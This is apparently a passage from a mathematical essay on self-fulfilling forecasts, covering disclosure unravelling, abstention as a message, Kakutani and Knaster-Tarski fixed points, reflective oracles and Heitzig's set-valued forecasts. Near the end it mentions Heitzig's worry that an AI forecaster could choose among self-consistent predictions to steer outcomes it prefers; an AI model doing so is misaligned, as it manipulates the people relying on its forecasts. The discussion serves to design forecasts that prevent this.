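A pool lasts only if the agency is willing to give the same report in every situation in the pool. Economists who study disclosure have shown that someone with private information may be unable to maintain such a pool even if they want to. This result, called unravelling, concerns sellers who know more than buyers about what they are selling.

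Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may label the box with the number of apples or a vaguer true statement such as "at least three", or leave it blank, but may not lie. Grossman argues that buyers will conclude that a blank box is empty, rather than assume it holds an average number, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more.

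Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and buyers at first assume that a blank box holds the average, 50. Sellers with more than 50 apples then gain by labelling their boxes. Once they do, blank boxes hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 gain by labelling theirs. The average falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on, until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label. Grossman stresses that buyers can work this out from the seller's motives alone, without any experience of the seller.

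Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more the buyer purchases. The salesman may conceal data but not misreport them. Milgrom requires the buyer to draw some conclusion from every report and act on it in their own interest. This rules out, as unreasonable, a buyer who ignores everything the salesman says, much like the audience that infers nothing. In every equilibrium that meets the requirement, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. The buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

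Something similar can happen to an agency that wants to prevent outbreaks and can publish laboratory results proving which strain is circulating. Suppose that strains have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, so people initially take silence to mean 1/2. That belief makes them careful enough to stop any strain with a threshold below 1/2, so the agency is content to stay silent about those strains. With any other strain, an outbreak is certain if the agency stays silent, so it loses nothing by publishing.

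Once people notice this policy, they can infer from silence that the threshold is below 1/2. The decoding equation becomes d = (1/2 − d)/(1/2), so they now read silence as 1/3. They take less care, and strains with thresholds between 1/3 and 1/2 now cause outbreaks after a silence. The agency starts to publish those results too. As this repeats, the value people infer from silence falls to 1/4, then 1/5, and so on towards 0.

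Full disclosure works better in the apple market, where buyers know what each box is worth once every seller has labelled every box. If the agency publishes every laboratory result, people know exactly which strain they face, but for almost every strain no probability is self-consistent. The strains no longer share one pool with a stable meaning, and almost every one becomes a separate case of the threshold example.

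### When a pool survives

The unravelling argument rests on assumptions that a forecaster may not satisfy. The forecaster must care what people believe, because one with no stake in the outcome has no particular reason either to break up the pool or to preserve it. It must also be able to prove its claims with little effort or expense. Grossman limits the argument to facts that buyers can check without effort or expense, such as the number of oranges in a box, and notes that a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers might have to give the patient years of medical training. A laboratory result may be similarly hard for an audience to check.

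People must also know that the agency has the information. Milgrom's buyer can detect any concealment, as if they could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits a 1985 paper by Dye with showing that unravelling is incomplete if silence might be due to ignorance. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has an example in which a seller's information about quality is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is good says so, but one who knows it is bad stays silent, so buyers can't distinguish them from a seller who doesn't know.

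Suppose half of all products are good and the seller's test is inconclusive 20% of the time. The silent sellers are then the 40% whose tests show a bad product and the 20% whose tests are inconclusive. Half of the inconclusive group have good products, so 10 of every 60 silent sellers do, and buyers should put the chance that a silent seller's product is good at one in six. If every test were conclusive, they should put it at zero.

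Doubt of this kind can also give the agency's silence a stable meaning. Let thresholds again be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose that the laboratory fails to identify the strain in a quarter of winters, which the public cannot distinguish from a refusal to publish. When the agency has a result, it publishes it if silence would lead to an outbreak. Silence then settles at d = 1/3:

- The laboratory fails in 1/4 of winters. In the other 3/4, the agency stays silent if the threshold is below 1/3, which adds another 1/4. In total, half of all winters are silent.
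- Outbreaks follow silence only in winters when the laboratory failed and the threshold is 1/3 or more. These make up 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 of all winters.
- One sixth is a third of one half, so people who take silence to mean 1/3 are right.

If the laboratory fails in a share q of winters, the same reasoning gives d = √q/(1 + √q). Even a 1% failure rate keeps the meaning of silence at about 9% rather than 0. This settles what people should believe after a silence, but after a published result they still face a strain for which no belief is consistent.

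The cost of disclosure can also sustain a pool. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* studies people whose information differs in age while the facts keep changing. When conditions tend to return to normal, the difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as information gets older, so any positive cost of certification rules out full disclosure. In the equilibria it describes, people with fresh information pay to certify it, while those with stale information stay in a pool. Likewise, an agency whose data are nine weeks old would gain little by proving that they are not ten weeks old.

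Another assumption is that the audience can respond to small changes in belief. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, consider a buyer who chooses between nothing, a product, and the product with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants the add-on if the expected quality is at least 3/4. Suppose the seller profits only from selling the add-on. The seller can then give the same report for every quality from 1/2 to 1. The average quality in that range is 3/4, so the buyer takes the add-on, and even a seller with a perfect product gains nothing by proving it. Full disclosure is still a possible equilibrium in their model, but so are others in which the seller withholds a lot of information.

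A government that can only open or close the schools resembles this buyer. If silence already leads the government to close them, an agency that wants them closed gains nothing by publishing more alarming evidence. The public in the story of the strains adjusts its care gradually, so the agency has a reason to publish whenever a little more worry would stop an outbreak.

Limited attention has a milder effect. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has N pieces of data but the buyer can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. If a salesman with ten test results presents the best three, the buyer has an upper limit for the other seven but no longer assumes that they are as bad as possible, because the salesman had no room to report them.

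### How people read silence in experiments

Unravelling also requires people to be as suspicious of silence as the theory says. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could credibly reveal private information or withhold it, and a receiver then chose an action. They also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the withheld information, so they could tell whether unravelling failed because senders misjudged receivers or because receivers misjudged silence.

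Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions were also strongly related to their stated beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about withheld information in both their beliefs and their actions.

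Jin and colleagues studied facts that the receiver's reaction could not change, so their results do not measure how people respond to a missing forecast. The results do cast doubt on whether people fully work out what a silence means the first time they encounter it. The qualification about feedback matters for forecasting because an agency that issues one winter forecast a year gives people very few chances to learn.

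If people's inference is incomplete, the agency's pool can stop unravelling after a single step. Suppose people still take silence to mean 1/2 after the agency starts publishing results for every strain with a threshold of 1/2 or more. The agency is now silent only about strains with lower thresholds, and people who believe 1/2 are careful enough to stop all of them. No outbreak follows a silence, so s = 0, and the agency has no reason to publish more. The public resembles the receivers in the experiment. It overestimates the risk because it doesn't allow for the agency's habit of withholding reassuring results.

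It can even give s a definite value when silence is revealing. In the threshold example, suppose the policymakers put the risk at 20% before the bulletin, and experience of silence moves them only a quarter of the way from that figure towards the true probability. Then s = 1 is stable. Outbreaks follow every silence, so the policymakers raise their estimate from 20% to 40%. Since that is still below their cutoff, they do nothing, and the next silence also ends in an outbreak. The agency can privately predict this correctly, while the policymakers underestimate the risk by 60 percentage points.

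If policymakers move halfway, they reach 60% and impose distancing, so s falls to 0. Moving halfway from 20% to 0 then takes them to 10%, so they do nothing and the outbreak is certain again. Policymakers who move less than 37.5% of the distance react predictably to silence but badly misjudge what it means. Those who move further have no stable reaction.

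## Randomised reports and equilibria in games with messages

Policymakers who revise their estimate too far after each silence never settle on a reaction if their only options are to impose distancing or do nothing, but they could settle if they imposed distancing only some of the time. Suppose again that they start from an estimate of 20% and move halfway towards the true probability of an outbreak after a silence. If they impose distancing after one silence in five, outbreaks follow the other four, so s = 0.8 and their estimate rises to 50%. This is exactly their cutoff, so they may see no reason to prefer either option and can keep imposing distancing after one silence in five. Their estimate is still 30 percentage points below the true probability.

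The agency can also randomise which number it announces. In the threshold example, this can make an announced number come true, so the agency does not need to abstain.

### Filling the jump

Suppose many households, rather than one authority, react to the forecast. A household loses 1 if it stays at home for the winter. If it goes out, it loses 2 if there is an outbreak and nothing otherwise, so a household that believes the probability of an outbreak is p expects to lose 2p by going out. It stays at home if p is above 1/2 and goes out if p is below 1/2. Let the probability of an outbreak equal the share of households that go out. A forecast below 1/2 then makes the outbreak certain, and a forecast above 1/2 makes it impossible, as in the threshold example.

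If the forecast is exactly 1/2, both choices are equally good for households on average, so they may make either one. If half of them go out, the probability of an outbreak is 1/2 and the forecast is correct.

To describe this audience, we need a rule F that gives a set of possible probabilities for each forecast:

- F(p) contains only 1 if p is below 1/2;
- F(1/2) contains every number from 0 to 1;
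- F(p) contains only 0 if p is above 1/2.

A forecast p can now come true if p is a member of F(p), and 1/2 is.

In 1941 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to rules like F, which assign a set to each point. He proved that some point x belongs to its own set F(x) under these conditions:

- The rule F applies to a non-empty set X in a space of finitely many dimensions. X is closed, bounded and convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
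- For each x in X, F(x) is a non-empty, convex subset of X.
- F has a closed graph: if points x₁, x₂, … approach x, and members y₁, y₂, … of their sets approach y, then y belongs to F(x).

The original threshold rule breaks the last condition. The forecasts 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on approach 1/2 and all lead to a probability of 0, but f(1/2) is 1. Allowing either 0 or 1 to follow a forecast of 1/2 closes the graph, but a set with only those two members is not convex, and 1/2 is not in it. The theorem applies once every probability between 0 and 1 can follow a forecast of 1/2. Adding N to the reports does not help. No straight line joins N to the numbers, so X is no longer convex.

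Households that understand their situation could reach the same division after an abstention. Half going out is the only division at which no household would gain by switching, so s = 1/2, and people who take silence to mean 1/2 are right. But this division is stable because the households are indifferent between going out and staying in, and a published forecast of 1/2 would also have been right.

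When households are indifferent, half of them may go out, but indifference does not guarantee that share. If only 40% go out whenever the agency announces 1/2, outbreaks follow 40% of those forecasts. Households that notice this will start to go out, which pushes the share back towards half.

There is less room for this when the audience has a written rule for ties. In 1990 the economists Leo Simon and William Zame proposed a way to fill such jumps in games whose payoffs change abruptly, as in auctions when two bids are equal. At each jump, their method allows the limits of nearby payoffs and averages of those limits, then selects values for which an equilibrium exists. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, object that tie-breaking rules are an essential part of many auctions, and that "to change them is to analyze a different game". Their objection applies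 to an emergency plan that requires distancing only above 1/2, because the plan already specifies what happens at 1/2. The objection is weaker for the households, because nothing in their situation determines what they do at 1/2.

### Oracles that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same freedom at ties to let computer programs predict one another. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. The paper's oracle takes a program M and a fraction p, and indicates whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle, as long as it stops and outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1.

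The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random.

Suppose a program, like the program D in the halting problem, queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

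A program that asks the oracle the same question twice may well get different answers, because the oracle randomises each answer independently. Suppose the program outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². This equals 1/2 when x is about 0.707, so the oracle can still answer consistently.

The probability of the program's output changes smoothly with x, no matter how differently the program treats each answer. Adding a third fixed answer, such as "don't know", would not help here, just as it did not help with D. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet the requirement for all such programs.

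The oracle is right about the defiant program's overall probability, since both "at least 1/2" and "at most 1/2" are true. But its answer does not predict the program's output in the run where the program receives it, because the program outputs 0 after every answer of 1. An observer can still find the overall probability by asking about other fractions, since the oracle always answers 1 for fractions below 1/2 and 0 for fractions above it.

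Programs can also use the construction to play games against each other. A program choosing between two actions queries the oracle about which has the higher expected payoff and follows the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these programs play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. When players need to randomise, the randomness comes from the oracle's answers when two actions have equal expected payoffs.

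No ordinary program can serve as an oracle for all these questions, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs strategies that a program can compute by making successive guesses that eventually settle. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players do not know which game they are playing.

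### A forecaster who tosses a coin

An ordinary forecaster can also randomise, by picking one of several numbers at random and announcing it. The audience reacts to that number without learning the odds used to pick it, and keeps to its rule even at the cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem about this uses regret. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight and scored on the same data. A learner is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

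Their learner deploys models θ₁ to θ_T in turn, and each model may influence the data that follow it. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that the learner chooses each model deterministically from the data so far. It also assumes that the learner can guarantee low regret whatever data arrive, even if an opponent picks the data after seeing the model. Let μ be the mixture that deploys one of the T models at random, with equal probability. Then, for every fixed model θ′, averaging over the data as well,

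expected loss of μ ≤ expected loss of θ′ on the data that μ produces + Regret/T.

A mixture with this property is stable to within Regret/T. The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond to the models, so it holds even when their response is discontinuous.

The proof starts by writing the expected loss of μ as the average of the T models' expected losses. The actual loss in any round may differ from the expected loss, but these differences average to zero. The remaining gap between the learner and θ′ is at most the average regret, and the regret guarantee holds for any data the audience might produce.

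In the threshold example, suppose the agency tosses a fair coin to decide whether to report 0.50 or 0.51. Its loss is the squared difference between the number it reports and the outcome, which is 1 for an outbreak and 0 for none.

| Announced number | Outcome | Squared loss | Loss of a fixed 0.50 on the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.2601 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25505 | 0.25 |

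Half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so no fixed forecast would have had a lower average loss than a forecast of 0.50. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.00505. If the agency announced 0.50 every time, its loss would be slightly lower, at 0.25. But an outbreak would then follow every announcement, and in hindsight a fixed forecast of 1 would have had zero loss.

If the higher number is 1/2 + ε, the mixture falls short of stability by (ε + ε²)/2, which the agency can make as small as it likes.

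An agency can reach such a mixture by announcing the average of all past outcomes. If it starts with 0, it then announces 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. Its average regret is about 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. Farina and Perdomo give the forecasts in this example as 1/2 and slightly below, but under their own rule the forecasts are 1/2 and slightly above. If every forecast were at or below 1/2, an outbreak would follow each one and the average would rise.

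Each number the agency announces is still wrong. An outbreak is certain after 0.50 and impossible after 0.51, so the forecasts are off by 0.50 and 0.51 in opposite directions and match the outcomes only on average. Anyone who keeps a record will also learn that 0.50 means an outbreak and 0.51 means none, and policymakers who act on this will no longer follow the threshold rule. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to audiences that react to the whole history of forecasts, but the guarantee is still about averages.

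Perdomo has a similar theorem about bias, where the choice of test matters a lot. Let y be the outcome and p the forecast. A test gives each forecast a weight c(p), and the forecaster passes if the average of c(p)(y − p) is close to zero. With c(p) = p, the mixture of 0.50 and 0.51 scores about −0.005. But with c(p) = 1 for forecasts above 1/2 and c(p) = 0 for all others, it scores −0.255.

No way of choosing numerical forecasts can pass both that test and its mirror image against the threshold audience, because every forecast above 1/2 is too high by more than 1/2 and every other forecast is too low by at least 1/2. Perdomo's theorem holds for any response function, but only for collections of tests that some online algorithm can pass on every sequence of outcomes.

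### What a mixture cannot do

No mixture of numbers is exactly stable in the threshold example. The squared loss is at least 1/4 after every announcement, and equals 1/4 only after 1/2. If outbreaks occur in a share m of cases, the best fixed number has an average loss of m(1 − m), which is below 1/4 unless m = 1/2. An exactly stable mixture must do at least as well as that number, so it would have to consist entirely of 1/2 and lead to outbreaks half the time, but an outbreak always happens after 1/2.

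Khan and colleagues would close the remaining gap by weakening the definition of probability. In ordinary probability theory, the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finitely many events. An agency could then give probability 1/2 to the numbers greater than 1/2 and at most 1/2 + ε, however small ε is, while giving each particular number in that range probability zero. If it gave the remaining probability to 1/2 itself, its loss would be exactly 1/4 and the mixture would be exactly stable. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in such strategies.

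Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, object that nobody can construct an explicit example of such a probability. The agency has no practical way to draw a number that is above 1/2 but closer to it than any other, so it would have to use something like 0.51 and accept a small error.

If the agency can report only "outbreak" or "no outbreak", randomising does not give even approximate stability. Suppose a false report has a loss of 1 and a true one has a loss of 0. The threshold audience makes both reports false, so every mixture has a loss of 1. But for the outcomes a mixture produces, at least one of the two reports would have been right half the time or more, so every mixture is at least 1/2 away from stability. Farina and Perdomo's theorem does not apply, because no deterministic learner can keep its regret low against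 an audience that makes every choice wrong. If the agency can report numbers, it can choose two forecasts that have almost the same loss but lead to opposite outcomes.

Adding N to these two reports helps only if the designer sets a low enough penalty, k, for abstaining. Suppose k is less than 1. A stable mixture can't include "outbreak" or "no outbreak", because each use of either incurs a penalty of 1 when N would have incurred only k, so the agency must always abstain. With s = 0.7, a fixed report of "outbreak" would be false in 30% of the cases where the agency abstains, so abstaining is stable if k is at most 0.3. If k is 0.4, no mixture of the three reports is stable.

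### Abstention as a message in a game

In the examples so far, the audience's response to each report has mostly been fixed in advance. In game theory, the audience is a player with aims of its own, and "no forecast" is one of the messages it may receive. If there are finitely many reports and possible responses, an equilibrium always exists by John Nash's theorem, which covers every game with finitely many players and actions. The equilibrium may need mixed strategies, in which players choose between their actions at random.

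Kakutani's theorem gives a proof that an equilibrium exists. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities that sum to one, and the set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex. Let F assign to each combination of strategies the set of best replies to it. At least one best reply always exists, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so these sets are non-empty and convex. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so F has a closed graph. The theorem therefore guarantees that F has a fixed point, where every player is making a best reply to the others.

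Including N adds one more entry to the agency's list of probabilities. The theorem applies with or without N, but it doesn't guarantee a correct forecast in either case. Suppose the agency must announce "outbreak" or "no outbreak" and wants to be right, while a hostile council hears the announcement and wants to make it wrong. Whichever the agency announces, the council makes it false. Neither can do better, so this is an equilibrium in which every forecast is false.

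The threshold example can arise from such a game. Suppose the agency announces any number p from 0 to 1, and the council decides whether an outbreak happens. The agency wants the squared error to be small, and the council wants it to be large. The council therefore causes an outbreak if p is below 1/2, prevents one if p is above 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2. In equilibrium the agency announces 1/2, because any other number would lead to a larger error.

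After a forecast of 1/2, the squared error is 1/4 whatever the council does. The council may therefore always cause an outbreak, always prevent one, or toss a coin, and each choice is part of an equilibrium. The forecast is correct only if the council tosses a fair coin, which it has no particular reason to do.

A friendly authority that understands the situation would not follow the threshold rule. Since distancing always works and an outbreak is otherwise certain, it would only need to compare the loss from distancing with the loss from an outbreak. If distancing causes a loss of 40 and an outbreak a loss of 100, the authority imposes distancing whatever the agency reports, and a forecast of 0 is correct. If distancing causes a loss of 120, the authority never imposes it, and a forecast of 1 is correct. Nash's theorem guarantees reactions that suit the players' aims, whereas the original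 problem takes the audience's reactions as given.

### Messages that everyone ignores

Economists call a message cheap talk if nobody can verify it and it affects payoffs only by changing what the receiver does. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model in 1982. *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria* (2017) credits them with the result that a cheap talk game always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message is unrelated to what the sender knows and the receiver acts on prior beliefs.

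Babbling is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The receiver does best to ignore messages that contain no information, and the sender gains nothing by choosing messages carefully if the receiver ignores them.

Suppose that one winter in five is dangerous, meaning that an outbreak will happen unless policymakers impose distancing. In other winters no outbreak is possible. The agency knows which kind of winter it is, but policymakers ignore its bulletin and do nothing, because a 20% risk is below their cutoff. If the agency picks its messages at random, outbreaks follow 20% of its silences and 20% of its announcements of "90%", so forecasts can be badly wrong in equilibrium.

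Policymakers who take silence to mean 20% are right here, but they already believed 20% before the bulletin. The agency also doesn't need to be silent, because if an audience ignores every message, f has the same value, s, for all of them, and announcing s would be a self-consistent forecast. A babbling equilibrium therefore cannot be a case where abstention succeeds and every numerical forecast fails.

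### When an extra message restores an equilibrium

In some games with infinitely many signals, adding messages creates an equilibrium where there was none. Greinecker and colleagues give an example, which they trace to Eric van Damme and Alejandro Manelli. Ann privately learns her type t, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and sends Bob a number a from −1 to 1. Bob sees a but not t, and chooses b to be either 1 or −1. Ann's payoff is −|t − b + a|, and Bob's is a × b.

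Bob does best to choose 1 after a positive number and −1 after a negative one, and he is indifferent after 0. Ann wants his choice to match her type, and wants to send a number close to 0. If her type is 1 and she sends 0.1, Bob chooses 1 and she loses 0.1. She would lose only 0.01 by sending 0.01, and since there is no smallest positive number, she could always do better with a smaller one. Her best choice could therefore only be 0, and only if Bob then chose 1. If her type is −1, her best choice could again only be 0, but Bob would have to choose −1.

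Ann's number reveals her type however small it is, unless it is 0. Bob cannot tell the types apart when he receives 0, so at least one type would rather send some tiny nonzero number, but has no best one to send. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which Bob responds sensibly to every number.

Adding one more signal, 0*, with the same payoffs as 0 restores the equilibrium. Ann sends 0 if her type is 1 and 0* if it is −1. Bob is indifferent after both signals, so he can choose 1 after 0 and −1 after 0*. Ann then loses nothing, which is her best possible outcome, and neither player has a reason to change.

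*Cheap Talk and Sequential Equilibria in Signaling Games* (Manelli, 1996) covers signalling games in which, roughly, payoffs are continuous and the sets of actions are closed and bounded. One can approximate such a game by finite games with more and more signals. Each finite game has a sequential equilibrium, in which players act sensibly at every point, including points they do not expect to reach. Manelli proves that the limit of these equilibrium outcomes is an equilibrium outcome of the original game with cheap talk added.

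"No forecast" can serve as 0* in the threshold example under narrow conditions. Suppose the penalty for abstaining is 1/4 whatever happens, the same as for announcing 1/2, and that policymakers respond to abstention by imposing distancing, so that s = 0. If the agency tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 1/2 and abstaining, outbreaks happen half the time. Its average loss is 1/4, and no fixed number would have had a lower average loss on the same outcomes. This mixture is therefore exactly stable, which no mixture of numbers alone can be.

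For other values of s, the agency must abstain with probability 1/(2(1 − s)), which is possible only if s is at most 1/2. With s = 0.7, outbreaks would follow at least 70% of its reports however it divided them between 1/2 and N. Even where the mixture is stable, neither report is a good guide on its own. When s = 0, for example, an outbreak always follows a report of 1/2 and never follows N.

One extra report is generally much less than Manelli's theorem requires. Cheap talk accompanies a signal and leaves its payoffs unchanged, so Ann could attach a message to any number she sends. An agency reports "no forecast" instead of a number, and abstaining usually has its own drawbacks and effects. If sending 0* reduced Ann's payoff by 0.1, she would send −0.01 instead, and the original problem would return.

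Adding one message may also not be enough. Suppose Ann has three possible types, each a different direction on a map, and signals by drawing an arrow, which may have length 0. Bob chooses one of the three directions and wants the one closest to the arrow's direction. Ann loses the length of her arrow, plus 2 if Bob does not choose her type's direction. Every type wants to draw the shortest possible arrow in its own direction. At length 0, the types need three different responses from Bob, but the zero arrow and a single duplicate of it can serve only two types, so the third still has no best arrow.

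Manelli also shows that if the original set of signals has no isolated points, an approximate equilibrium of the game without cheap talk can come as close as one likes to any equilibrium outcome of the game with it. Ann, for instance, could send 0.001 or −0.001 depending on her type and lose only 0.001. In an earlier working paper, *Sequential Equilibria and Cheap Talk in Infinite Signaling Games. Part 2*, Iorio and Manelli conclude that in such cases adding cheap talk "does not fundamentally alter the nature of the game". The set of numbers from 0 to 1 has no isolated points, but adding "no forecast" as an ordinary signal introduces one, N, so the enlarged set does not meet the condition.

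Matthew Jackson, Leo Simon, Jeroen Swinkels and William Zame proved a related result in 2002 for games with ties, such as auctions. In their solution, bidders report their private information, and the rule for breaking ties may depend on those reports. They show why ties may need to be broken this way with an example of two bidders who each know a private number between 0 and 1. The object's value to each bidder is 5 plus the bidder's own number minus four times the other's. The highest bidder wins and pays their bid.

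Jackson, Simon and colleagues had claimed that this auction has no equilibrium if the tie-breaking rule ignores the private numbers, but Andreas Blume found one in which the same bidder wins every tie. Their *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"* (2004) repairs the example by adding a small chance that a second object is available, and proves that the claim then holds. Their general method lets bidders report any private number, which is far more communication than one extra "no forecast" message allows.

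Greinecker and colleagues restore equilibrium by requiring that players observe earlier actions with some noise. They assume that payoffs and the available actions vary continuously, and that the probability density of what a player observes also changes continuously with the actions. A forecast that everyone reads exactly does not meet the last condition. Suppose instead that the threshold policymakers hear the agency's number with a bell-shaped error that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the agency sends 1/2, they hear a number above 1/2, and so impose distancing, half the time. The probability of an outbreak is then 1/2, as the agency forecast.

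## Weaker statements in place of silence: sets, counterfactual and conditional forecasts

Noise can make a forecast of 1/2 come true because policymakers no longer hear exactly what the agency said. The agency could instead publish something less exact, such as a range of probabilities. It could also answer a different question, such as what would happen if nobody read the forecast, or what will happen under each policy the government might choose. The agency would be claiming less than it does in an ordinary forecast, but people may learn more than they would from silence.

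### The range from 0 to 1

The agency can always publish "the probability of an outbreak is between 0 and 1". However people react, the resulting probability is in that range, so the statement is true for every audience, including the hostile council. But it would be equally true of any other event, so readers learn nothing from it, just as they learn nothing from an abstention that asserts nothing.

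The range can still have a different effect from an abstention. Suppose the threshold policymakers impose distancing after 70% of abstentions, so that s = 0.3, but treat a published range as its midpoint. The midpoint of the full range is 1/2, where they do nothing. An outbreak is then certain after "somewhere from 0 to 1" and has probability 0.3 after "no forecast", although neither report contains any information about the outbreak.

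With these policymakers, only the full range passes the simplest test for a set C, that it contain f(C), although a narrower range would be more useful. Whatever range they read, an outbreak is then either certain or impossible. If it is certain, the range must include 1 and have a midpoint of at most 1/2, so it must run from 0 to 1. If it is impossible, the range must include 0 and have a midpoint above 1/2, so it would have to extend beyond 1, which a range of probabilities cannot do.

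### A stricter test for sets

Heitzig has two further objections to the simple test. The first is that more than one answer may pass it. For the bank whose depositors panic at any forecast above 1/2, both 0.1 and 0.9 are self-consistent, so the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, and no smaller set does. The forecaster must then choose between a forecast that makes the bank's failure unlikely and one that makes it likely. Heitzig worries that an AI system could learn to use such choices to bring about outcomes it prefers, and designed the set-valued method to remove the choice. The method was therefore meant for cases with several self-consistent forecasts, whereas the threshold example has none.

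The second objection is that readers may narrow the answer down. Someone who reads "10% or 90%" may settle on 90% and act on that, and nothing in the answer tells them not to. This is the reason for Heitzig's stricter test, which in symbols is

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

C must equal the set of reactions to all its subsets. The answer therefore can't include extra probabilities that no reading of it would produce.

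In the bank example, suppose depositors stay calm if the forecaster refuses to answer, so the reaction to the empty set is 0.1. The set {0.1} passes, because its only subsets are itself and the empty set, and both lead to 0.1. The set {0.9} fails, because its empty subset leads to 0.1, which is not in {0.9}. If depositors instead panicked at a refusal, {0.9} would pass and {0.1} would fail.

### Why a self-consistent set always exists

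If F(C) is the set of reactions to all subsets of C, then the stricter condition is F(C) = C, and the acceptable answers are the fixed points of F. Both the inputs and the outputs of F are sets of probabilities, so the equation makes sense for every answer, including the empty set.

The proof that F has a fixed point uses the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which requires F to be monotone, meaning that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). F is always monotone, because every subset of C is also a subset of any set that contains C. The proof does not require continuity, so f can have jumps, unlike in the 1954 theorem.

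The argument is similar to the earlier one for response functions that never decrease, but uses inclusion between sets instead of the order of numbers. A set C is sealed if F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no reading of C leads to a probability outside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. Let L be the set of probabilities that belong to every sealed set.

1. If C is sealed, then L ⊆ C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. This holds for every sealed C, so F(L) ⊆ L, and L is itself sealed.
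2. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is sealed too. L is contained in every sealed set, so L ⊆ F(L).

Therefore F(L) = L. Every fixed point is sealed, so L is the smallest fixed point. Heitzig proposes that the predictor report L, which leaves it nothing to choose.

The empty set is a subset of every set, so every fixed point contains f(∅), the reaction to a refusal. The empty answer therefore is never a fixed point. If people react to the empty answer as they do to "no forecast", then f(∅) = s, and the agency must include s in its answer even though it is not abstaining. This makes sense if some readers may ignore the answer and behave as though the agency had published nothing.

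### The method applied to the threshold example

Let the reaction to a refusal be 0.3, and suppose again that policymakers judge any other set by its midpoint, halfway between its lowest and highest values. One can find the smallest fixed point by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly:

1. The empty set leads to 0.3, which gives {0.3}.
2. Policymakers who read 0.3 do nothing, and an outbreak is certain. This gives {0.3, 1}.
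3. Policymakers who settle on 1 impose distancing, and no outbreak happens. This gives {0, 0.3, 1}.
4. The eight subsets of {0, 0.3, 1} lead to no new probabilities, so the process stops.

The agency now has a self-consistent answer, "0, 0.3 or 1", although no single number was self-consistent. If policymakers settle on 1, the outcome is 0, and if they settle on 0, the outcome is 1, so both outcomes are in the answer. This answer is also the only fixed point, because any fixed point must contain 0.3, therefore 1, and therefore 0, and these policymakers never produce any other probability.

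But the answer only lists every probability that any report could bring about. Heitzig considers publishing such a list instead of using the method and rejects it as almost uninformative, yet for this audience the method returns the same list. The agency also knows more than it publishes. If policymakers take the answer {0, 0.3, 1} as a whole, they respond to its midpoint, 1/2, by doing nothing, so the agency knows that an outbreak is certain.

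Scattered sets are awkward to report, so Heitzig also offers a version in which every answer must be an interval. The steps are the same, except that each one also fills in any gaps. The first step gives 0.3 alone, the second gives the interval from 0.3 to 1, and the third gives the whole range from 0 to 1. That answer was available from the start, and it gives no more information about the outbreak than an abstention does.

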